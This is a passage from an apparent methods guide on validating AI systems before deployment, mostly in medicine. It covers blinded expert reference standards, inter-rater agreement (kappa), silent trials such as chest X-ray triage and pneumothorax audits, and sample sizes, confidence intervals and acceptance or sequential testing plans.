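An expert who has seen the system's answer may be swayed towards it because of automation bias. The reference standard then partly consists of the output it is supposed to test, so the system looks more accurate than it is. Statisticians call this incorporation bias.

A physician on Fox and colleagues' team, who was also an author of the paper, regraded ten facts that their AI pipeline had found missing from notes and graded as critical. The physician called one of the ten critical when grading blind, and six after a second look with the blinding removed. The researchers attribute half of the difference to context that the physician had overlooked in a fast first pass, so some of the changes were probably improvements. Blind readers therefore need the same background material that the system had, and enough time to use it.

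Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured the effect of seeing an AI's diagnosis on people with much less knowledge than experts. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. For each image in the AI-assisted session, a student recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final answer. The students changed 243 of their 2,550 answers, or nearly 10%. Experts would presumably change fewer, but the procedure works for them too. If each expert has to submit a judgement before seeing the AI's output, the organisation keeps a reference that the AI hasn't influenced and can also measure how much the output changes experts' answers.

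The adjudicator needs blinding as well. An adjudicator who knows which opinion came from a colleague and which from the software can side with the colleague out of habit, or with the software because it seems objective. It is better to present the two opinions in random order without naming their sources. When Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of their own agent's decisions, they each reviewed every case separately and then settled their differences by discussion, and neither saw the agent's decision until they had finished. They supported 545 of the decisions.

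### An unblinded adjudication of 650 chest scans

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an FDA-cleared AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive chest CT scans. The tool marks and measures lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. It agreed with the report on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in only 104 scans. The other 546 (84%) had at least one discrepancy, and in 340 (52% of all the scans) the discrepancy concerned a nodule that the researchers classed as actionable. A thoracic radiologist with 21 years of experience then reviewed the 546 scans and sided with the original report in all but two.

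This result may be less damaging to the tool than it first appears, because the adjudicator was not blinded and could see both the AI's output and the original report. The adjudicator had also co-written the study and was reviewing reports from colleagues at the same institution. Agreement in 544 of 546 cases could mean that the reports were nearly perfect, or that the adjudicator sided with colleagues whenever a case was arguable. A blind review would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

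The radiologists who wrote the reports could also see the AI's output. As the researchers point out, this could have made the tool look better than it was, though the low agreement suggests that many radiologists paid the output little attention. Nobody re-examined the 104 scans where the tool and the report agreed, so any nodule that both missed was not counted.

The 84% counts every scan on which the two differed about any nodule's size or location, however slightly, and the researchers give no tolerance for differences in measurement, so it is not an error rate either. Even the 52% may include some trivial cases. Two of the published examples of missed actionable nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm, while the study's threshold for a solid nodule was generally 6 mm. Of the 340 serious discrepancies, 180 concerned detection, but the researchers did not separate nodules that the tool missed from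 those it invented. The study is good evidence that this tool and these radiologists often disagree, but a hospital can't use it to determine the tool's sensitivity.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Before relying on experts, an organisation should have at least two of them judge the same cases independently and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both call most cases negative will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

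kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts judge 100 cases.

| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: negative | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 80 of the 100 cases. Each calls 30% of cases positive, so if their judgements were unrelated, they would both say "positive" in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "negative" in 49% (0.7 × 0.7). They would therefore agree on 58% of cases by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) applies to the labelling of legal arguments, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

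Moderate agreement between experts is also common outside medicine. Zhang and Chen compared two studies in which researchers had separately judged the same 70 functions from a software security dataset. One team had asked whether each function was vulnerable, and the other whether its "vulnerable" label was accurate. The teams agreed on 77% of the functions, compared with 49% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.55. In *MA-Bench* (2026), four experts graded language models' work on operational planning and split two against two on 26 of 190 items. Their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.42.

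Kappa can fall below zero even when people agree on most cases. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored the form of legal issue summaries identically 79% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would have produced high agreement. The expert reviewers in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) agreed 74% of the time on whether an AI answer was free of hallucinations, but kappa was again negative. The researchers regarded this as a known defect of kappa and switched to Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to very common or very rare answers.

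However, a low kappa can be a fair warning for anyone looking for rare errors. Suppose that experts A and B again agree on 80 of 100 cases, but only one of those is a case they both call positive, and each also calls ten cases positive that the other calls negative. Kappa is then −0.02. The raw agreement is high because both experts called the same 79 cases negative, but they agreed on only one of the 21 cases that either called positive. These experts can't supply a usable list of positive cases. An organisation should report this overlap of 1 in 21 next to kappa, since it is easier to understand and doesn't depend on how many negatives were in the sample.

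Clearer instructions can raise agreement substantially. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the severity of errors without a written guide, kappa was 0.18. Two models given definitions, examples and a fixed order of questions reached 0.66. Part of the gain came from changing the models and the items, but a comparison closer to the original still gave 0.50 to 0.56.

### What low agreement means for an error rate

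Suppose expert A's judgements in the table above are the reference standard and expert B is the system under test. B finds 20 of A's 30 positive cases, a sensitivity of 67%, and raises false alarms on 10 of the 70 negatives. An AI system as good as B would fail a pass mark of 90%, even though neither expert is known to be better than the other. A miss rate of a few per cent means little if a second expert would "miss" a third of the cases.

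Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, turn this into a rule. If the reference is a majority vote and a share *p* of experts vote with the majority, another similar expert can expect to score about *p*. They tested the rule by scoring three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five others had labelled. The three scored about 95% where the five were unanimous or nearly so, and 63% where the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

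Disputed cases can also hide a system's weakness. The radiologists did far better than the AI models at spotting tubes, pacemakers and other support devices when the reference was clear. On the disputed X-rays, the radiologists' scores fell slightly below the models', which barely changed. Averaging over all the cases would make the models look closer to the radiologists than they are. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. They also advise treating an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

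The knee X-rays that Baltay and colleagues used are a real case of an uncertain reference. The public collection they came from labelled 25 of the 50 images positive and 25 negative. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded them again without seeing those labels, the AI's output or each other's grades, and met to settle their differences. They called 21 images positive, 6 negative and 23 borderline. The AI's output stayed the same throughout, but its error rates did not:

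| Reference standard | Positive cases found | Spurious findings among negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 17 of 25 (68%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Panel, borderline images left out | 15 of 21 (71%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Panel, borderline counted as negative | 15 of 21 (71%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Panel, borderline counted as positive | 24 of 44 (55%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

The panel judged three of the AI's seven original "false positives" to be correct and the other four to be borderline. This doesn't prove the original labels wrong, because kappa within the panel was only 0.18 on the full five-point scale and 0.38 on positive versus negative, and the panel tended to grade higher than the collection had. Baltay and colleagues therefore describe the panel as a competing reference, not a corrected one. Because they chose the images to include a set number of the AI's errors, none of these rates measures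 its ordinary performance.

An organisation can guard against this by deciding, before anyone reads a case, how to count borderline cases and how much agreement to require. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) measured agreement with a statistic related to kappa and set minimum levels in advance of 0.80 for one question and 0.667 for another. Its experts reached 0.53 and 0.49. Agreement also varied by subject, from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, so a panel can be a sound reference for some of a system's work and a poor one for the rest. Where agreement falls short, the organisation should clarify the definitions and have the experts read a fresh set of cases, or look for a later outcome to replace their judgement. More readings of the same kind would make the error rate look more precise without settling what counts as an error.

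## Running the system silently before anyone acts on it

During a silent trial, the system processes live cases while the people responsible for them work as usual and can't see its output. This shows the organisation how the system performs on local cases without exposing anyone to the system's errors. The organisation also gets expert judgements that the system can't have influenced, which are much harder to obtain once staff can see the output.

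### From live connection to decision

The organisation should connect the system to the data feed it will use after launch, because a tidied folder of past cases can hide problems. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that makes this connection for AI models that analyse pathology slides. At set intervals, the software searches the laboratory's records for new slides, submits each one to the model and stores the result. The search may overlook an eligible slide, the image file may be missing, or the result may arrive too late to be useful. The organisation should count these failures, because the system still misses a tumour if the slide never reaches the model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) identifies this kind of infrastructure, rather than accuracy, as the main constraint on putting imaging AI into hospitals.

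The organisation then stores the outputs where the staff handling the cases can't see them. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, for example, a model at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months, and the hospital kept the predictions hidden from clinicians. If a system can also take actions, the organisation must stop it from ordering tests, sending messages or changing records during the trial.

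Each log entry should include the case, the time, the output, any failure and the software version. If the vendor updates the software during the silent run, the results before and after come from two different systems, so the organisation should freeze the version or analyse the two periods separately.

An expert judges the cases without seeing the system's output. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for this in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto, where a model estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating. A medical trainee who is not responsible for the patient at the time scans a code at the bedside and records a risk estimate. The app reveals the model's estimate only after this, and the trainee can then correct it and comment on it. The researchers planned to measure the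 model's performance against the corrected estimate, but the trainee has already seen the model's estimate when correcting it. The trainee's first estimate is therefore the safer reference, and the comments are more useful for explaining why the trainee and the model disagreed.

When the organisation compares the outputs with the reference standard, some apparent errors will not be the system's. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that if staff notice a patient deteriorating and prevent a crisis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, because the record shows no crisis. People also make mistakes when extracting information from records. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study in which AI models collected hospital quality measures from patient records. Nearly half of the discrepancies between the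 models and human staff were human errors. Disagreements therefore need adjudication, as does a sample of the cases where the system and the expert agreed.

Finally, the organisation compares the error rates with the pass marks it set beforehand. It can put the system into use, repair it and run another trial, restrict it to the cases it handles well, or reject it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that even a passing system start with a pilot in which a person approves its actions and staff have a tested fallback.

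### The pneumothorax audit before and after launch

The Royal College of Radiologists designed its pneumothorax audit to run twice, first in shadow mode and again once clinicians can see the AI's findings. In the silent phase, staff can calculate what the College calls the enhanced detection rate:

enhanced detection rate = true cases that the AI found and the original report missed ÷ all confirmed cases

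Suppose radiologists' reports mention 92 genuine cases of pneumothorax. The AI flags 85 of these, plus eight that the radiologists missed and an expert then confirms.

| | Flagged by the AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the radiologist's report | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Missed by the radiologist | 8 | Unknown | At least 8 |

There are 100 confirmed cases, so the enhanced detection rate is 8%. This is the most the AI could add, because radiologists might not accept all eight correct flags. The rate also doesn't include false alarms, so it would still be 8% if the AI had wrongly flagged another 500 films.

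The College also describes the rate in words, as the proportion of missed cases that the AI could have flagged, but this differs from the formula. In this example it would be 100%, because the audit only detects a radiologist's miss when the AI flags the film. The formula is more useful, although its denominator also omits cases that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

The simple audit, which covers only flagged films, would find the eight extra cases but not the seven that the AI missed. The rate calculated from those films alone would be 8.6% (8/93).

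In the live phase, staff repeat the audit and compare detection rates for radiologists and emergency doctors with each group's rate in the silent phase. Emergency doctors often have to treat a patient before the radiologist's report is ready. For each correct flag, staff check whether the emergency notes had already recorded the pneumothorax. A higher detection rate in the live phase would suggest that the AI helps doctors recognise the condition sooner, although a change in the mix of patients could produce the same result.

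The AI's accuracy is harder to measure once the system is live, because radiologists write their reports after seeing its findings. If a radiologist accepts a false alarm, the audit counts it as a true positive. Measuring accuracy reliably after launch therefore still requires radiologists to read some cases without seeing the AI's findings.

### Choosing a threshold in Greater Manchester

Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) used a silent trial to decide how to configure a system before launch (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). The system looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and each hospital has to choose which ones move an X-ray up the radiologists' reading queue. Radiologists still read the X-rays that aren't moved up, so missing a cancer at this stage means a delay.

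The system ran silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested at seven hospital trusts in June and July 2024. At a cancer rate of 1%, only about 138 of these would show lung cancer, and many of those patients would not yet have a diagnosis. The researchers therefore measured sensitivity on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and used the silent trial to estimate how many X-rays each setting would prioritise.

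| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Sensitivity for lung cancer | Share of films prioritised | Estimated cancers not prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 13 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 6 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 4 |

The clinicians chose the list of 32 abnormalities. Compared with the shortest list, it moves about 1,500 more films up the queue over the two months and brings forward an estimated seven more cancers. Extending the list to 41 would move up another 2,250 films for about two more cancers, which is hard to justify because each film moved up delays others.

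The workload figures are reliable because they come from counting flags on live cases, but the error rates are much less reliable. Every cancer in the older group was one that a radiologist had already reported as an abnormality needing follow-up, so the sensitivity figure excludes cancers that radiologists overlooked. Nobody re-examined the 13,802 films, and Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "false positives" may have been undiagnosed cancers. They also chose the settings and measured the results on the same data, which they describe as calibration, not independent validation. The authors include employees of the companies that supply the AI and the platform it runs on.

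### Two trials that changed how a model would be used

The kidney model that failed because of an image format went through two silent trials. The first ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys. Kwong and colleagues then fixed the format problem and retrained the model on the original and new images together. They needed a second trial on new patients because they had used the first trial's cases to repair and train the model. In that trial, the model's area under the curve was 0.91. They also compared results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postcode. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group, and specificity varied more but stayed above 50%.

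*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary pathology slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. On 765 past samples, the area under the curve was 0.90 for tissue from the original tumour but 0.76 for tissue from places the cancer had spread to, so the researchers ran the live, silent trial only on tissue from the original tumour.

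The researchers also chose two thresholds in advance. A score below the lower one would count as negative and a score above the upper one as positive, so only samples in between would need a rapid laboratory test. In the silent trial the area under the curve was 0.89, and the researchers estimated that this workflow could avoid up to 43% of rapid tests without making the screening less accurate. The laboratory carried on as before, so it didn't avoid any tests during the trial, but this let the researchers compare the model with full genetic sequencing, an unusually good reference standard that doesn't depend on the model's output.

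### Urgent cases that clinicians missed

Suppose during a silent trial the system flags a pneumothorax on a film that the radiologist reported as normal. Staff can't sensibly act on every such flag, because the system is unproven and most of its flags may be wrong. In Greater Manchester, only about 132 of the 2,987 films that the chosen setting would have prioritised were likely to show cancer. Passing on every flag would also mean the trial was no longer silent. But once an expert has confirmed the pneumothorax on the film, the finding no longer depends on the AI, and there is no good reason to keep it from the patient's doctor.

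The expert therefore has to look at the film in time, because opening the results after six months can't help a patient with a pneumothorax. The College's protocol has an expert confirm the cases that radiologists missed, but it doesn't set a deadline or assign anyone to contact the doctor. Before the trial starts, the organisation should list the conditions that can't wait and arrange for an expert who isn't treating the patients to review the system's flags for them the same day. The expert can report a confirmed case through the hospital's usual channel for correcting a report. The trial data should keep the original report and the AI's output unchanged, so that the case still counts as a miss by the radiologist and a find by the system.

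The organisation also needs a way to trace a result back to a patient. Bramley and colleagues anonymised their data before analysis, which protects privacy but makes it harder to follow up a suspicious film. Keeping a separate, secure key that links results to patients would allow follow-up while still protecting privacy.

Silent trials often go ahead without patients' consent. The ethics board in Toronto waived it because the trial did not change anyone's care and asking every patient in intensive care was not feasible. The Manchester trial counted as a service evaluation and needed no formal ethical approval. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the board must also decide whether the system is a medical device. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues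 that researchers should at least tell patients about a trial that may affect clinical decisions. That argument doesn't cover a completely silent trial, but it probably covers one in which experts pass on urgent findings, so it would be sensible to tell patients about that kind of trial.

### How researchers report silent trials

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which met its criteria. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as the area under the curve or positive predictive value. Far fewer described checking the outputs against what local clinicians found to be true, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. A good score from a silent trial may therefore rest on a weak reference standard. The studies also reported relatively little about involving staff and patients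 or how people would use the system.

These trials still have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group called CANAIRI, whose leader also worked on the review, is developing some. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), the group's introductory commentary, recommends using a silent trial to check much more than accuracy. A silent trial can also test data security, help choose thresholds, and show whether the system fits into daily work and whether it performs worse for some groups of patients. McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run one before adopting an AI tool.

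Until the guidelines appear, anyone judging a silent trial can ask whether the software version stayed the same, who could see the outputs, who supplied the reference standard and what they knew, and how many eligible cases never got a result.

### Parallel running in payroll and fraud detection

A company that replaces its payroll software may run the old and new systems side by side for a few months, paying staff from the old system and investigating every payslip on which the two differ. This practice, called parallel running, has the same weakness as checking only the cases where an AI and an expert disagree. If both systems apply the same wrong tax rule, the payslips will match and nobody will investigate them.

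A bank can test a new fraud model similarly by having it score live card payments while the existing model decides which ones to block. The reference standard is late and incomplete, because customers may take weeks to report a fraudulent payment and the bank may never learn whether a blocked payment was genuine. The bank can therefore measure the new model's errors much better on payments that went through than on blocked ones.

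### What a silent trial can't show

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the output, which needs a separate test. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that a silent trial also can't show whether the system improves results. Finding that out requires comparing people who use the system with people who don't.

Shadow mode can still help with such a comparison. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians at the health care provider Penda either saw alerts from an AI or had the same software running unseen in the background. The researchers could see which alerts the second group would have received and compare what the two groups did. Real use also revealed that slow computer systems at the clinics were delaying the AI's feedback, a problem that testing before launch had missed.

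Error rates become harder to interpret once staff act on the output. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a useful system can then appear to get worse, because its alerts help to prevent the events it predicts. The silent trial provides a baseline that the organisation can't easily recreate after launch, so all its data is worth keeping.

A trial also can't reveal a fault that doesn't occur while it runs. If a fault affects one admission in 5,000, a trial of 1,052 admissions, like the one at Great Ormond Street, has an 81% chance of including no examples (0.9998¹⁰⁵²). That trial ran from January to June, so it would also have missed any problem that arises only in the autumn. Running for longer helps, but it is an inefficient way to look for rare faults. The orthopaedic guide recommends also testing the system on deliberately difficult cases before anyone relies on it, such as scans distorted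 by metal implants or showing anatomy unlike anything in its training data.

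## Choosing the sample size and the decision rule

The clinics in the earlier example will accept critical omissions in no more than 1% of a scribe's notes. If experts check 100 notes and find no critical omissions, the scribe could still miss that pass mark, because a scribe with critical omissions in 2% of its notes would produce 100 clean notes 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Before the check begins, the clinics need to decide how many notes to review and how many critical omissions to allow.

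### Confidence intervals for an error rate

A confidence interval is a range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the result from a sample. The "95%" describes the method, which would produce an interval containing the true rate for about 95% of random samples.

The usual textbook formula relies on the normal distribution and works badly when errors are rare. Suppose that 2 notes out of 100 contain an error:

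| Method | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.2% to 7.0% |

The normal approximation gives an impossible lower limit and an upper limit that is too optimistic. If the sample contained no errors, the interval would run from 0% to 0%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with samples of 100.

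The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that the true rate would produce. With an observed rate *p*, a sample of *n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The exact method calculates its limits directly from the probability of each possible number of errors. Its upper limit is the true error rate at which this many errors or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

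*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the exact method for small samples or very few failures. Wilson works well for describing an error rate, but the exact method is safer for a pass-or-fail decision.

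*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a Wilson limit to decide whether an AI agent's diagnoses could skip review by a clinician. The rule required evidence that at least 95% of these diagnoses were correct. By Wilson's formula, 52 correct diagnoses out of 52 are enough, while the exact method requires 59. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a 7% chance of getting 52 in a row right, so the Wilson rule accepts such an agent slightly more often than the 5% implied by its 95% confidence level.

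A pass mark concerns only the upper limit of the error rate, so the organisation can use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk at that end. Most software gives two-sided intervals, whose upper limit is higher, making the pass mark harder to meet. For no errors in 299 cases, the exact one-sided upper limit is 1.0% and the two-sided one is 1.2%. The organisation should specify in advance which it will use.

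### The rule of three

When a sample contains no errors, the one-sided limit has a simple form. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With no errors in 300 cases, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calculates that lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 cases without an error.

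The rule also gives the frequency of the rarest type of case that a sample is likely to include. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, written for lawyers who search large document collections, specifies samples of 400, 1,200 and 6,000 for different checks. These samples have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any type of document that makes up 0.75%, 0.25% or 0.05% of the collection, respectively. Each percentage is 3/*n*. According to the protocol, the size of the collection hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a clinic with 50,000 notes needs about the same sample size as one with 500,000.

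All this assumes that reviewers notice every error. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 5% takes 59 clean transcripts if the reviewer is perfect, but 119 if the reviewer misses half of the errors. (Its figures for a 2.5% limit, 99 and 199, are too low. The same formula gives 119 and 239.)

The organisation also has to count the right cases. For sensitivity, only the positive cases in the sample matter. In a worked example from JD Supra, a legal news site, a lawyer reviews 383 randomly chosen documents. If 123 are relevant and the software finds 92 of them, its sensitivity is 75%, with an interval of 66% to 82%. If only eight are relevant and it finds six, the sensitivity is again 75%, but the interval is 35% to 97%. (The article says that every value in such a range is equally likely. In fact, values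 near the observed rate fit the data better than those near the ends.)

To show a sensitivity above 90%, the system must find all of 29 positive cases. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample would need about 2,900 cases to include that many. The same arithmetic applies to a sample of cases the system did not flag.

### Acceptance plans and their two risks

Factories have long used acceptance plans to decide whether to take a batch of parts. As the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains, a plan consists of the number of items to inspect and the largest number of defects that still allows the buyer to accept the batch. An organisation can use the same kind of plan for an AI system. To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, it can choose any of these:

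| Cases checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.2% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| About 2,550 | 17 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% | 5% |

The last column gives the risk of accepting a bad system, which factories call the consumer's risk. It is 5% for every plan because "95% confidence" requires it. The other columns show the risk of rejecting a good system, the producer's risk. A system with an error rate of 0.5%, half the maximum acceptable rate, fails the 299-case plan 78% of the time and the 628-case plan 61% of the time.

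A plan that allows no errors is safe and requires few reviews, but it suits only systems that are far better than the pass mark. If each review takes five minutes, 299 cases take 25 hours and 2,550 take more than 210 hours. The organisation should estimate the system's true error rate from a silent trial or a small pilot, then choose a plan that a system with that error rate would probably pass. If the estimate is close to the pass mark, the sample needed to show whether the system meets it may be too large to review.

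According to CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* (2019), the usual targets in industry are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's. These are poor defaults for a hospital, because wrongly accepting a system can harm patients, while wrongly rejecting one usually means delay and another round of testing.

Failing a plan doesn't prove that a system is bad. In one set of patients with abdominal pain, 96.7% of the diagnoses that Qiu and colleagues' agent would have sent through without review were correct. That is above their 95% target, but the confidence interval ran from 94.0% to 98.2%, so the true rate could have been below the target. An organisation in this position can say only that the evidence is insufficient. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, also requires evidence that a system is good enough, and would certify it only if the upper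 limit of the failure rate is no higher than a figure fixed publicly in advance.

Readers of another organisation's result should check how many cases it is based on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports that human reviewers working with an AI made inconsistent decisions on 2.8% of tenders, below a limit of 5% "with 95% confidence". Eight inconsistent decisions in 286 would just support that claim, but three in 107, which is the same rate, would not, because the true rate could then be 7%.

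Most organisations will have several pass marks, at least one for missed cases and one for invented findings. Lonkar warns that separate 95% limits don't give 95% confidence in all of them together, and suggests dividing the 5% risk between them. An organisation needs to do that if it wants to claim that every limit is correct, but not if it only wants to keep the risk of accepting a bad system at 5% and requires the system to pass every test. A system that falls short of any pass mark has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The bigger problem is that good systems become more likely to fail. A system with an 87% chance of passing each of four unrelated tests will pass all four only 57% of the time.

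The opposite happens when a system needs to pass only one of several tests. Two tests that each have a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system can carry a combined risk of almost 10%. Qiu and colleagues first tested the agent's diagnoses from a single run. If these failed, they tested a slower method that ran the agent five times and looked for agreement. In patient groups where neither method was good enough, their procedure wrongly certified the agent at most 3.5% of the time. But in one of these groups the agent diagnosed only 48% of all cases correctly, so it was easy to reject. The risk of wrongly passing a system also increases when an organisation tests five vendors and buys whichever passes, or retests a failed system on a new sample.

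### Stopping early

Suppose the clinics choose the 299-case plan, find one error and decide to continue to 473 cases. They find a second error and continue to 628. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of accepting a scribe with a true error rate of 1%, but trying all three in turn raises that chance to 9%. Extending the sample further, and allowing one more error each time, would raise it more. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who checks an ordinary significance test after every case is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

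Looking at the results in stages is legitimate if the plan allows for it from the start. US rules for inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, include a two-stage plan. If the first 228 containers don't give a clear result, inspectors examine another 288 and accept the lot if they have found no more than three defects in all 516. In *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), reviewers check medical records in batches and stop when they have enough evidence or when further review is unlikely to show good performance.

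Sequential testing goes further and allows a decision after any case. The classic method, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running score. To test whether the error rate is below 1%, the clinics choose a better rate for comparison, such as 0.5%, and then:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each correct note, multiply the score by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005.
3. After each error, multiply it by 0.005/0.01, or 0.5.
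4. Accept the scribe if the score reaches 20, and reject it if the score falls to 0.1.

Each multiplier is the probability of that result at an error rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at 1%. Zhou and colleagues compare such scores to a gambler's winnings. The auditor bets that the scribe's error rate is below 1%, and if it isn't, the bets don't make money on average. A scribe with a true rate of 1% or more therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however often the clinics check the score. A scribe with a rate of 0.5% or less has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever falling to 0.1.

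A scribe that makes no errors passes after 595 notes, and each error adds about 138 to that total. Four errors in the first 90 notes lead to rejection. By Wald's approximation, a scribe with a true error rate of 0.5% needs about 1,600 notes on average before a decision, compared with 2,550 for a fixed plan with similar risks. But an unlucky run can take longer than the fixed plan, and even a scribe that makes no errors needs about twice as many notes as under the 299-case plan.

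A comparison rate of 0.1% would cut the minimum to 332 notes, but each error would then add about 254 notes. The clinics must choose this rate before they start. If they run out of money before the score reaches either limit, the result is inconclusive. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses a related method because tests of AI models often end when the budget is spent.

### Random and enriched samples

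A random sample shows how the system performs on the organisation's ordinary work, but it contains few rare cases. An enriched sample includes extra positive or difficult cases. If 1% of cases are positive, reviewers would need to check about 10,000 random cases to find 100 positive ones, while a search of past records might find them in a day.

In *The Challenge Dataset* (2022), Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues used both kinds of sample to test a commercial AI system at Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals in Ontario. The system sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. The researchers collected 250 ordinary X-rays and 160 chosen for a particular difficulty, such as poor image quality, an unusual condition or a single isolated finding.

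They based the size of each group on the sensitivity they expected and the lowest they would accept. For example, if the true sensitivity is 95%, 68 abnormal X-rays give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 85%. The same chance of showing that it is above 90% requires 203 abnormal X-rays.

The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9%. The researchers measured 75.2% (95% confidence interval 66.8% to 82.4%) on the ordinary X-rays and only 50% to 52.5% on those with critical, unusual or isolated findings. The system and three others they tested all missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

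The study shows that a few hundred local cases can expose a large gap between a developer's claims and local performance. The X-rays described as random were the 250 most recent ones, so they might not represent the whole year. The researchers decided how many difficult cases of each kind to include, so the figures for those cases are of little use for estimating how often the system fails in ordinary work.

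Enrichment distorts the predictive values most. In the first worked example, only 15% of the system's flags were correct. On an enriched sample of 100 positive and 100 negative cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 90 correct flags and 5 false ones, a positive predictive value of 95%. A sample of only positive cases can't reveal false alarms.

Enrichment can also distort the measured sensitivity. It will look worse than it is in ordinary work if the positives are difficult, and better if they are textbook examples. Positives taken from old reports, as in the Greater Manchester trial, leave out the cases the original experts missed.

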